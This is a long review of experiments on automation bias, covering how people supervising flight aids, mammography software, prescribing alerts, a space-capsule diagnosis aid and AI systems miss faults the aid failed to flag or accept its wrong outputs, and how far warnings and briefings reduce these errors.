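This makes it harder to train supervisors and to measure whether the training works. An instructor can teach people to look at a gauge every two minutes, and an eye tracker can confirm that they do, but they may still fail to notice an abnormal value. In the space-capsule experiments described earlier, some participants opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A course that increases the number of checks may therefore reduce errors by much less than expected, and evaluators can find out only by counting the errors.

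### Cancers without a mark

In breast cancer screening, specialists look for small abnormalities that are often hard to see even without automation. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) ran the best-known experiment on omission errors in this work, reported in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, to find out how often specialists miss a cancer that the software has failed to mark. An earlier clinical trial had included only about 16 such cases, so they assembled a set of 60 cases that included many more of them. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had failed on 20 of these 30, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place.

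To hide how badly the software performed on this set, the researchers kept the number of cases the same as in each set from the trial, the number of cancers only slightly higher, and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. All 20 readers had taken part in that trial and had used the software at its normal level of performance. Their instructions were to study the X-rays in the usual way before looking at the marks.

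On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might have been too hard for anyone to see. To find out, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same X-rays without the software. When the software had marked nothing, the unaided readers detected 46% of the cancers and the aided readers 21%. These cancers were hard to see, since unaided readers missed more than half of them, but the software also seems to have made aided readers miss about half of the rest.

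The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The aided group should have had an advantage in qualifications, because it included 12 radiologists, the most highly qualified kind of reader in the trial, while the unaided group had only six. The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. The software failed on two-thirds of the cancers, while the version the readers knew had failed on only about a third in the trial. The 21% therefore describes what happens when the software misses a cancer, but does not measure how often patients are harmed.

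The readers' behaviour may also have been sensible. The software put at least one mark on 73% of the healthy cases in the set, and it had marked healthy cases about as often in the trial. A case with no marks was therefore unusual, and a reader used to the software could reasonably take it as a sign that the case was healthy. The researchers had chosen many of these cases because that inference would be wrong.

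Evidence from actual screening is less direct. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 comparison that covered 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities and more than 300,000 patients. The comparison found no benefit from this older kind of software, and sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was significantly lower with it. This fits the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, but the lower sensitivity could also come from differences between facilities or patients, or from the attention readers need to dismiss false marks.

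### Prescriptions without an alert

Prescribing software alerts doctors to dangerous choices, such as two medicines that interact badly. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested such software with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine simulated patients from a list of either three or eight requested medicines. Every list contained exactly one medicine that the patient should not have. One of the nine errors was potentially lethal, and an expert rated five others as serious.

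For three patients, the students knew they had no alerts. For another three, the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases. A correct alert cut this to 8.3%, and the remaining errors came from students who overrode the warning, sometimes because the patient already took the medicine regularly. When the software failed to flag the danger, they missed it in 77.8% of cases. Students also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases where the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

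The design may exaggerate the effect of a missing alert. Whenever the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alert about another one. A student who dealt with that alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes people less likely to find a second. To measure the effect of a missing alert alone, the experiment would have needed cases with no alerts. But real prescribing software produces false alerts too, so the combination could also occur in practice.

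The results suggest that omission errors can occur even when people have only one task. Prescribing was the students' only task, apart from one interruption in some cases, and the interruptions made no difference. In the 1993 flight simulation, by contrast, people with a single task caught nearly everything. This may be because people can check a gauge at a glance, but to check a prescription they have to open the reference, read about the medicine and compare it with the patient's history. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that supports this explanation. People monitored automation less well when they had to remember the critical values for raw numbers than when a gauge showed the danger zone.

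If that explanation is right, students should have made more omission errors with longer lists of medicines, which take longer to check, but they did not. This is weak evidence against it, because list length hardly affected students who had no alerts either. They missed 48.3% of the errors in the long lists and 45.8% in the short ones. Eight medicines may not have been much harder to check than three, or the students may have known too little about the medicines for list length to matter.

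### How many misses an aid causes

These three experiments can be used to estimate how many of the missed faults people would have missed without the aid. In the table, the extra misses are the miss rate with the aid minus the miss rate without it. Dividing this difference by the miss rate with the aid gives the share of misses due to the aid. For Skitka's students, for example, 38 of every 41 misses were due to the aid. The calculation assumes that a person who would miss a fault alone would also miss it with an aid that failed to flag it.

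| Source | Task | Missed without an aid | Missed when the aid flagged nothing or the wrong item | Extra misses | Share due to the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Simulated flight | 3% | 41% | 38 points | 93% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 37% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Unmarked cancers | 54% | 79% | 25 points | 32% |

In all three tasks, the aid increased the miss rate by 25 to 38 percentage points. The share of misses due to the aid varies much more, mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. A red gauge is easy to see, so people who miss one with an aid would nearly always have caught it without one. With the cancers and the prescriptions, people working alone missed about half, so most of the misses in the aided groups would have happened anyway.

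This limits what training against automation bias can achieve. If a course taught the medical students to search as hard with the software as without it, their miss rate on unflagged errors would fall from 78% to 49%. To miss fewer, they would need to know more about medicines or search more thoroughly than they do when working alone. For the gauges, such a course could remove nearly all the misses without teaching the students anything new about the task. An accident investigator who finds that a supervisor missed an unflagged fault should therefore ask how often people catch such faults unaided before recommending this kind of course.

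The figures also show why organisations use aids that cause omission errors, since these aids can still lower the overall miss rate. Suppose prescribing software flags a share *q* of dangerous prescriptions. If doctors behaved like the students, they would miss 8.3% of the flagged ones and 77.8% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 8.3*q* + 77.8(1 − *q*) per cent. This is lower than the unaided rate of 49.1% as long as the software flags more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions. If it flagged 90%, doctors would miss about 15% overall, and about half of those misses would be among the 10% it did not flag.

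A more reliable aid may make people search less, so the 77.8% figure could be too low for software that flags 90% of dangers. But even if doctors missed every unflagged danger, the overall rate would rise only to about 17%. A good aid therefore still helps, if we assume that all errors are equally serious and ignore the harm from false alerts.

They may not be equally serious, though, and the patients who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. In their later review, Alberdi and colleagues point out that an aid can reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group. This can happen if the software often misses a kind of cancer that is common in that group. A specialist working without the aid would have caught some of those cancers, but the loss would not show in the average figures. Supervisors would benefit from knowing which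 cases these are, for the same reason that it helps to know about the old pumps.

### Omission errors with current AI

Few experiments with current AI systems isolate omission errors. It's much easier to test whether people accept a wrong answer, because the researcher only has to write one and count how many people follow it. To measure omissions, the researcher has to know everything the AI system should have found, include cases where it found too little, and have a comparison group work without it. In software development, for example, a study would need programs with known bugs, an AI reviewer that flags only some of them, and a comparison group of programmers who review the same programs unaided.

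Radiology has come closest to this design. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, the first without AI results and the other three with invented ones. The invented results included four false negatives, in which the supposed AI failed to flag an abnormality that needed follow-up. The radiologists missed more of these abnormalities with the AI results than without them. The result is more convincing because the session without AI came first, so familiarity with the X-rays should have helped the radiologists in the later sessions. But four X-rays and six readers give only 24 chances per session to make an omission error, so the experiment can show that the effect exists but can't measure its size precisely.

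Larger studies often report all missed cancers together. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and made their final decisions in consensus discussions. They detected 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. But they also recalled fewer healthy women with AI, 53 instead of 124.

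The radiologists may have become less willing to recall anyone. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and using it may have led the radiologists to return to the standards they apply there. Alberdi and colleagues found that the older software had a similar effect on decisions about borderline features. Some of the 39 lost cancers were probably omission errors of this kind, but the totals do not separate cancers that the AI flagged from those it did not.

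*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, separates the cancers that both the AI and the human reader missed from those that only the human missed. The AI read each mammogram first and a human read it second. In 1,760 readings, the human readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them (71%) and had correctly flagged the other 13. The AI may have caused the 32 om和ission errors, or those cancers may have been difficult for both the AI and the human readers. Only a comparison with readers working without the AI could show how many of the 32 a person would otherwise have caught.

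The 13 flagged cancers are a different problem, because the readers saw the correct output and rejected it. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and their median size was 11 millimetres. In one case, the AI marked a real cancer in the right breast and a false one in the left, and the reader dismissed both. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested in 2009 that false marks near a true one could lead readers to dismiss it by making it look like another mistake. Training people to distrust an aid could reduce omission errors but increase rejections of correct output, so a fair test of any course has to count both.

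Language models can also leave things out because of how a request is phrased. Shin gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem such as trapped air compressing a lung. The models almost always mentioned the dangerous problem when told to report all significant findings, but when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. These were not the newest models, and in further tests one leading model reported the danger even when the instruction was narrow. The experiment had no human supervisors, so it doesn't show how often people would notice these omissions.

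An omission of this kind is especially hard for the supervisor to spot, because a detailed report on the nodule looks complete and nothing in it suggests that the model could have reported something more urgent. But unlike the officers on the Royal Majesty, the supervisor can easily check by having a second model examine the case with an open-ended instruction. In Shin's test on 24 cases, this recovered every finding that the first model had left out. A supervisor who understands how a narrow question can lead a model to leave out a finding has a specific reason to make that check, and doesn't have to search every report at random.

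## Wrong outputs that supervisors accept

Supervisors very often accept wrong outputs, and some do so right after opening the readings that contradict them. This happens even though they can often check a diagnosis within seconds, which ought to make a wrong one easier to catch than a missing alert.

### Engines that pilots shut down

Some of the earliest evidence concerns cockpit checklists. In a simulation by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*), pilots had to deal with an engine problem, and the checklist led them to the wrong engine. Of those with an electronic checklist, 75% followed it, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. The error rate with paper suggests that the situation itself was confusing. The rate may have been higher with the electronic checklist because pilots can easily assume that the computer has already diagnosed the problem, whereas they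 have to diagnose it themselves before choosing a page of a paper checklist.

The 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During one simulated flight, every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to justify a shutdown, so they had broken a rule they knew.

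When the pilots explained their decisions, 67% recalled supporting signs of fire that had not been there. A pilot might reasonably act on a doubtful warning, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. But a pilot who had knowingly taken that risk would have had no reason to remember a second sign. The pilots may have imagined the signs at the time or filled them in later to make sense of what they had done. Either way, an accident investigator can't treat a pilot's sincere memory of a cross-check as proof that it took place.

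The same pilots made omission errors at rates of up to 55%. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on either type of error. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Similarly, Skitka found that students who thought the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Neither result shows that a sense of responsibility causes people to check. Careful people may both feel more responsible and check more, which would explain why imposing accountability on the pilots had so little effect.

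Other experiments have tested whether recommendations mislead people more than information does. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice. One told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. As Manzey and colleagues recount, both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than without any aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. The aid that recommended a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in 2007 with command and control decisions, where accuracy fell most when the aid had named a single best option.

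This is a reason to have aids give information and leave the decision to the supervisor. But a wrong diagnosis can mislead people badly even without a recommendation, as the space-capsule experiments show.

### After eighteen correct diagnoses

The cockpit studies do not show whether the pilots looked at the contrary evidence before they acted. The verification scores from AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation, can show this. AutoCAMS has five subsystems, such as oxygen and cabin pressure, and can produce nine malfunctions, including blocked valves and defective sensors. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant has to control the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until they order the right one. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that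 appears about twice a minute.

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for half a day to diagnose every fault without an aid. The next day, 42 of them worked with one of three versions of the aid, while the other 14 continued without one. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they had to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over the next two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

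Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. The error rate did not differ significantly among the three versions of the aid. It was 43% with the version that gave only a diagnosis and 36% with the version that also carried out the repair. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that an aid is safe if it stops short of recommending an action.

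Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake, and the other 7 had left the check incomplete. On average, these 18 students had checked about as thoroughly as those who caught the mistake.

While the aid was right, the students who later caught its mistake spent as long on each reading as those who did not. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. The others went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. They should have slowed down too if they had noticed the conflict and thought about which source to believe.

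### Three routes to a commission error

Working at the usual pace is only indirect evidence, since a student might notice a conflict and dismiss it instantly. A second experiment therefore tested what participants remembered. Reichenbach and colleagues first reported it in 2010, and the 2012 article gives a fuller account. In it, 88 engineering students used the aid that carried out repairs. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the important readings compared with one another.

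Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, nine of whom had not seen the aid give one before. They had arrived at the same error by different routes:

| Route to the error | What the log and the questions showed | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking | They had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | They had opened all the readings but could not report correctly what these showed | 4 |
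| Overruling the evidence | They had opened all the readings and could report the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students who had looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. The flow had been much lower, but it would have been normal if the aid had been right. Like the pilots who remembered signs of fire, these students reported what the automation had led them to expect. The one student who overruled the evidence could not clearly explain why.

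The questions were not unusually hard, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked. But poor recall does not prove that a student never took in a reading. Some students may have registered the low flow briefly and later remembered it as normal because they had accepted the diagnosis. The timing result from the first experiment makes this less likely. Together, the two results are fairly persuasive evidence that some students checked readings without taking them in, though the evidence still comes from few people.

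The two experiments produced 29 commission errors, 16 of which supervisors made after a complete check. An instructor who persuaded every supervisor to open every reading might therefore prevent fewer than half of such errors. Requiring supervisors only to confirm that they had looked would not have caught any of the 16.

Looking at evidence without taking it in also fits neither of the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. The weak form doesn't fit because these students consulted the accessible evidence, and the strong form doesn't fit because they didn't know it contradicted the aid. Clicking on the readings seems to have become a routine step towards confirming the diagnosis and no longer a way to check it, so it is hard to call this a decision to trust the aid.

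Only one of the 11 students overruled the evidence in favor of the aid. The proportion may well be higher elsewhere, because in AutoCAMS the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis and the students had trained on exactly these faults. A pilot who feels an odd movement in the controls, or a radiologist looking at a faint shadow, has weaker evidence against the aid. They may weigh that evidence and still choose the aid, sometimes for good reasons.

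The second experiment also fits poorly with the theory of learned carelessness. If each success makes people more careless, errors should be more common after longer runs of correct diagnoses. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be chance, and two hours in a laboratory can't reproduce years with a dependable machine. Still, much of the carelessness may develop within the first few successes.

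### How often people follow a wrong output

The rate of commission errors varies widely, even within AutoCAMS. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies by the Berlin group in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. The table compares the main experiments and includes the false prescribing alerts described earlier.

| Source | Wrong output | People followed it in | Errors in the comparison group |
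|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | False fire warning | 100% of cases | None tested |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Electronic checklist for the wrong engine | 75% | 25%, with a paper checklist |
| Skitka | Instruction that the gauges or map contradicted | 65% | Not possible |
| Lyell and colleagues | False alert about a safe medicine | 64% | 7%, without alerts |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Wrong diagnosis | 43% | 7%, working by hand |
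| Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis, first one seen | 20% | None tested |

The two Berlin experiments used similar students and the same simulation, but the rate in the second was less than half that in the first. This may be because participants in the second had to pass a 45-minute practical test to take part, whereas those in the first only had to answer questions about the procedures. The difference could also be due to chance, since each rate comes from just over 40 people.

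In the three experiments with a comparison group, the wrong output added between 36 and 57 percentage points to the error rate and accounted for at least two-thirds of the errors. Aids did not always account for so large a share of omission errors, but few people working alone make the particular mistake that an aid has suggested. A course that made supervisors judge as well with an aid as without one could therefore prevent most commission errors in these tasks, even if it taught them nothing new about the work itself.

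### Whether people check too little

These rates do not resolve Moray and Inagaki's objection, because none of them shows how much checking would have been right. Moray and Inagaki called the best amount, neither too little nor too much, "eutactic", and the Berlin researchers set out to define it for their task. Before running their experiments, they analysed each fault and listed the readings needed to be certain of the diagnosis. They also kept a longer list of readings that were useful but not essential. The verification score uses only the shorter list, so the standard does not depend on whether the participant later made a mistake.

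This standard is better than inferring carelessness from an accident, and the students did well by it. In the first experiment, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, and this figure did not fall over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues describe this as optimisation, because the students had learned which checks they could drop without losing any certainty. A researcher who had counted all the useful readings would have interpreted the same change as growing complacency.

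But checking enough to be certain is not always best, because checking takes time. Suppose a full check takes three readings of four seconds each, and the aid is wrong once in 19 diagnoses, as it was here. A participant who checks everything then spends 228 seconds, or nearly four minutes, for each mistake caught. A wrong repair order wastes 60 seconds on the repair and perhaps another minute while the participant finds the real fault. If time were all that mattered, the best policy would be to check nothing, and these students checked far too much.

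As with the pumps, the right standard for checking depends on how much a mistake matters, which the experiment does not specify. Nobody would hesitate to spend the four minutes if a real crew were breathing the air in the capsule, but the astronauts were imaginary and the students received 70 euros for taking part. A score below 100% shows that a student did not fully follow the instruction to check every diagnosis, but not that the student checked too little in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

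The aid was also worth following, even without checking its diagnoses. Students working by hand diagnosed about 91% of the faults correctly over the same period, while someone who accepted every diagnosis from the aid would have got 18 out of 19 right, or 95%. Checking could raise this to nearly 100%.

Some of the students' behaviour fits the idea that people skip more checks when checking takes more effort, though complicated checks are also easier to get wrong by accident. The students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 93.1% when it took three or four. For the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Users of the most automated aid skipped more of these steps than the others did, usually the interventions rather than the readings.

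Skitka's experiment is harder to explain this way. Her students could check an instruction by glancing at reliable instruments on the same screen. They thought the aid's instructions were wrong about 18% of the time, so by the earlier formula a glance was worthwhile if an error was more than about 5.5 times as bad as the effort of glancing. Even so, they followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions. The explanation could still be right, since the students were busy with the joystick and lost nothing by making a mistake, but only if they cared very little about a task they said they were working hard at.

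The students who looked at the readings without taking them in are the greatest difficulty for this explanation, because they had already spent the time and clicks that checking requires. The explanation would no longer rule anything out if it were extended to say that they clicked but saved the greater effort of thinking. It would then cover people who skip checks, people who complete them and people who complete them without paying attention. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same complaint about complacency. The effort of checking seems to explain well which readings people stop opening, but poorly why they fail to notice what is in the readings they do open. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model explains this failure better, since it allows attention to drift while people keep looking and clicking as before.

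### Wrong advice and missing advice

If wrong advice draws attention away from the evidence, it should do more harm than the sudden absence of advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Participants controlled a simulated environmental process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group never had an aid.

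The wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than the missing advice did. People who lost the advice mainly took longer, and their accuracy fell only modestly. Earlier comparisons of decision aids had been unfair because people were not equally prepared for the two failures. In this study, each group first experienced its type of failure after the same period of reliable advice.

The result makes sense if people who receive no diagnosis realise that they have to find one themselves. Users can notice when an aid that has always given advice suddenly gives none. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would have been much better off with a blank map than with one that showed the wrong position. But a supervisor has no such cue when an alarm fails to sound, so the result does not show that commission errors are generally worse than omission errors.

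Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their confidence is lower. This would give the supervisor a reason to slow down on particular cases, as the successful students in AutoCAMS did unprompted. It works only if an aid's confidence falls when it is wrong; otherwise, supervisors would find its mistakes even more persuasive.

### Reviewing the suggestions of an AI system

People who review the output of current AI systems often have no task other than finding errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of work with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language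 models had made in an earlier project. They scored the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

To reject a figure, half the workers only had to mark it as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the correct figure, which made disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. Those workers accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

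This extra effort differs from that in the pump example. The workers had to read the table in either case, and the additional work came only after they had decided that the AI was wrong. It seems to have discouraged them from reaching that decision. Many real systems have the same imbalance, where accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. A rule that discourages rejection also prevents some needless rejections, so whether it does harm depends on whether accepting a wrong output matters more than rejecting a correct one.

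Half the workers could win a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. A bonus should help if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. However, this study was a weak test of that idea, because the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95.

Early mistakes by the AI did not make the workers more careful either. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, and this had no clear effect on the other seven tables. People can learn from an aid's failure only if they notice it, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding from Berlin that failures affect people strongly. A student who ordered the wrong repair in AutoCAMS saw the alarm stay red, whereas a worker who accepted a wrong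 emissions figure probably never found out.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had measured them a week earlier in a survey that 1,230 of the workers completed. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result doesn't show that they make better reviewers in general. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same workers would have few errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject.

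How often workers caught the AI's mistakes depended very heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways.

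These workers may have looked carefully, taken in what they saw and still not known what it meant. The Berlin experiments could hardly have revealed this way of accepting a wrong output, because all their participants had learned to diagnose the faults by hand. It is also not clearly automation bias. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the workers would have made the same mistakes alone. But an organisation that asks people to review answers they could not have produced themselves should expect many such errors, and telling the reviewers to be vigilant will not help.

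### Estimates that move towards the AI's

Experts can usually interpret the evidence, but a wrong output may still shift their judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, again with an estimate from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

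With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test, followed the AI to the wrong side. The reverse happened in 29.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate is not comparable with the 43% in AutoCAMS, which counts only cases in which the aid was wrong. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was on the right side of the threshold and could not have caused such an error. If it was on the wrong side in, say, 140 of them, the rate for those cases would be at least 27%. Some of the 38 errors may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates on this task vary a good deal and a second attempt would sometimes have crossed the 25% line without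 any advice. A group that judged the images without the AI both times would have shown how often this happens.

The experts made half of their judgments against a ten-second countdown. They made 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it, although time pressure should have made the errors more common if competition for attention causes them. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time, which fits the attention explanation better than the unchanged count does. But with so few errors, a moderate change in their number could have gone undetected.

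In a statistical model of all 560 judgments, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore tend to settle at about 29%. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull toward a number that a person has already seen. The effect was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own.

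Splitting the difference between two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one, which is probably part of why the experts' average error fell. But it does not replace verification, because the expert who moves from 20% to 29% has not found anything in the image to justify the change. If the true figure was 20%, the new estimate wrongly puts the sample above the 25% line, and a laboratory may run a test that is likely to miss the mutation.

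## Whether warnings and instructions are enough

The simplest way to train supervisors is to tell them that the aid can fail and that they must check it. Many participants in the experiments described so far had already been told something similar. Manzey and colleagues told their students to check every diagnosis, and Lyell and colleagues told theirs to check every alert, yet both groups often followed wrong outputs. So a warning does not eliminate commission errors. It may still reduce them, but researchers have to compare people who receive different warnings to find out.

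### Three briefings for student crews

Skitka made this comparison in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs as 96 crews. Each crew flew four simulated flights with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In earlier experiments, her group had told participants that they could check the aid's instructions, but not that they must. Some may have thought checking was optional, in which case a firmer instruction would be an easy remedy.

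Skitka gave each crew one of three briefings. She told the first group, as usual, that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. She told the second group that they must check every instruction. She told the third group this too, and added that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. She also described omission and commission errors to this group and explained how to avoid them, by watching the instruments even when the aid gave no prompt and by checking every instruction it did give.

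Every student also heard that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. So even the first group had a general warning, and the experiment can't show what happens without one.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check the aid, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 | 43% |

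Skitka concluded that only the briefing about errors reduced commission errors. No briefing had a significant effect on omission errors. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), gives the same result. Working in pairs reduced neither omission nor commission errors.

Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and this made no difference. The prompt appeared with correct and incorrect instructions alike, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check. They could also read it without acting on it, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty looked at a screen that displayed SOL and DR.

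A description of the errors might work better than an order to check because students learn what a mistake looks like as well as what to do. For example, the aid names a gauge, and the student presses the button even though the gauge is normal. Someone who has that picture in mind may recognise the situation when it comes up. Another possibility is that students learned from the briefing what the experimenter was counting and adjusted their behaviour, since people usually like to do well in an experiment. The flights followed directly after the briefing, so the result does not show whether the effect would last a week, let alone through months of routine work.

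### How much the briefing achieved

The difference between the second and third briefings is less certain than the averages suggest, because crews within each group varied a great deal. Each group had 32 crews, with standard deviations of between 1.6 and 2.1 errors. A rough calculation from these figures gives the following differences:

| Comparison | Fewer wrong instructions followed | 95% confidence interval |
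|---|---|---|
| Errors briefing against "can check" | 1.25 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Errors briefing against "must check" | 0.72 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| "Must check" against "can check" | 0.53 | −0.4 to 1.5 |

The errors briefing worked better than the usual one, but chance could explain its advantage over the order to check, and the order may also have helped a little. Skitka reports that the errors briefing was significantly better than both of the others. However, she gives a test statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the briefings, while the averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. The lower figure is just large enough for a significant overall effect, but not for a significant difference between the errors briefing and the order to check. There may be a misprint or a mistake in the analysis.

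The third briefing added a description of the errors to everything in the second, so only the difference between the groups that received them shows what the description contributed. An instructor can reasonably use the whole third briefing, but the experiment is weak evidence that the description was responsible for its effect.

Skitka's result on omission errors rules out a very large benefit from the errors briefing, but it doesn't show that briefings reduce commission errors and not omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, with a standard deviation of 1.81. The briefing reduced commission errors by about a third. An equal reduction in omission errors would have been about 0.6 events, and an experiment of this size would have detected that only about a quarter of the time.

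There are still good reasons to expect such a difference. As with the flagged pumps, a wrong instruction shows when to check, but avoiding omission errors takes constant watching, and the briefing could not increase the attention students had for that. About half the crews made no omission errors, so the other half missed an average of more than three and a half of the six events. Advice to watch the instruments could help only the crews that were not already watching them.

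The benefit for commission errors was modest. Crews that had heard the error explicitly described and been ordered to prevent it by checking instruments on the same screen still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. In a session of 100 events, like the one in Skitka's first experiment, preventing 1.25 errors would raise the share of events handled correctly by a little over one percentage point, assuming students handled everything else as well as before. That is worthwhile for a briefing that takes almost no effort, but an airline could not rely on it to prevent accidents.

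### The same idea with airline pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested similar measures on professional pilots in a NASA simulator in a parallel study, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They varied whether crews received training about automation bias and whether the display prompted them to verify automated information. Neither the training nor the prompts had a significant effect on the crews' errors.

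Crews also responded to the false engine fire warning, as pilots flying alone had in the 1998 study, and some again remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Having a second pilot may not have prevented these false memories because both pilots had seen the same warning and taken part in the same decision.

The pilots may have gained less than the students because less of the briefing was new to them. Airline pilots learn early in their careers to cross-check their instruments, and those in the 1998 study already knew the rule they broke. Pilots also have years of experience with automation that is nearly always right, and a short briefing may not outweigh that experience.

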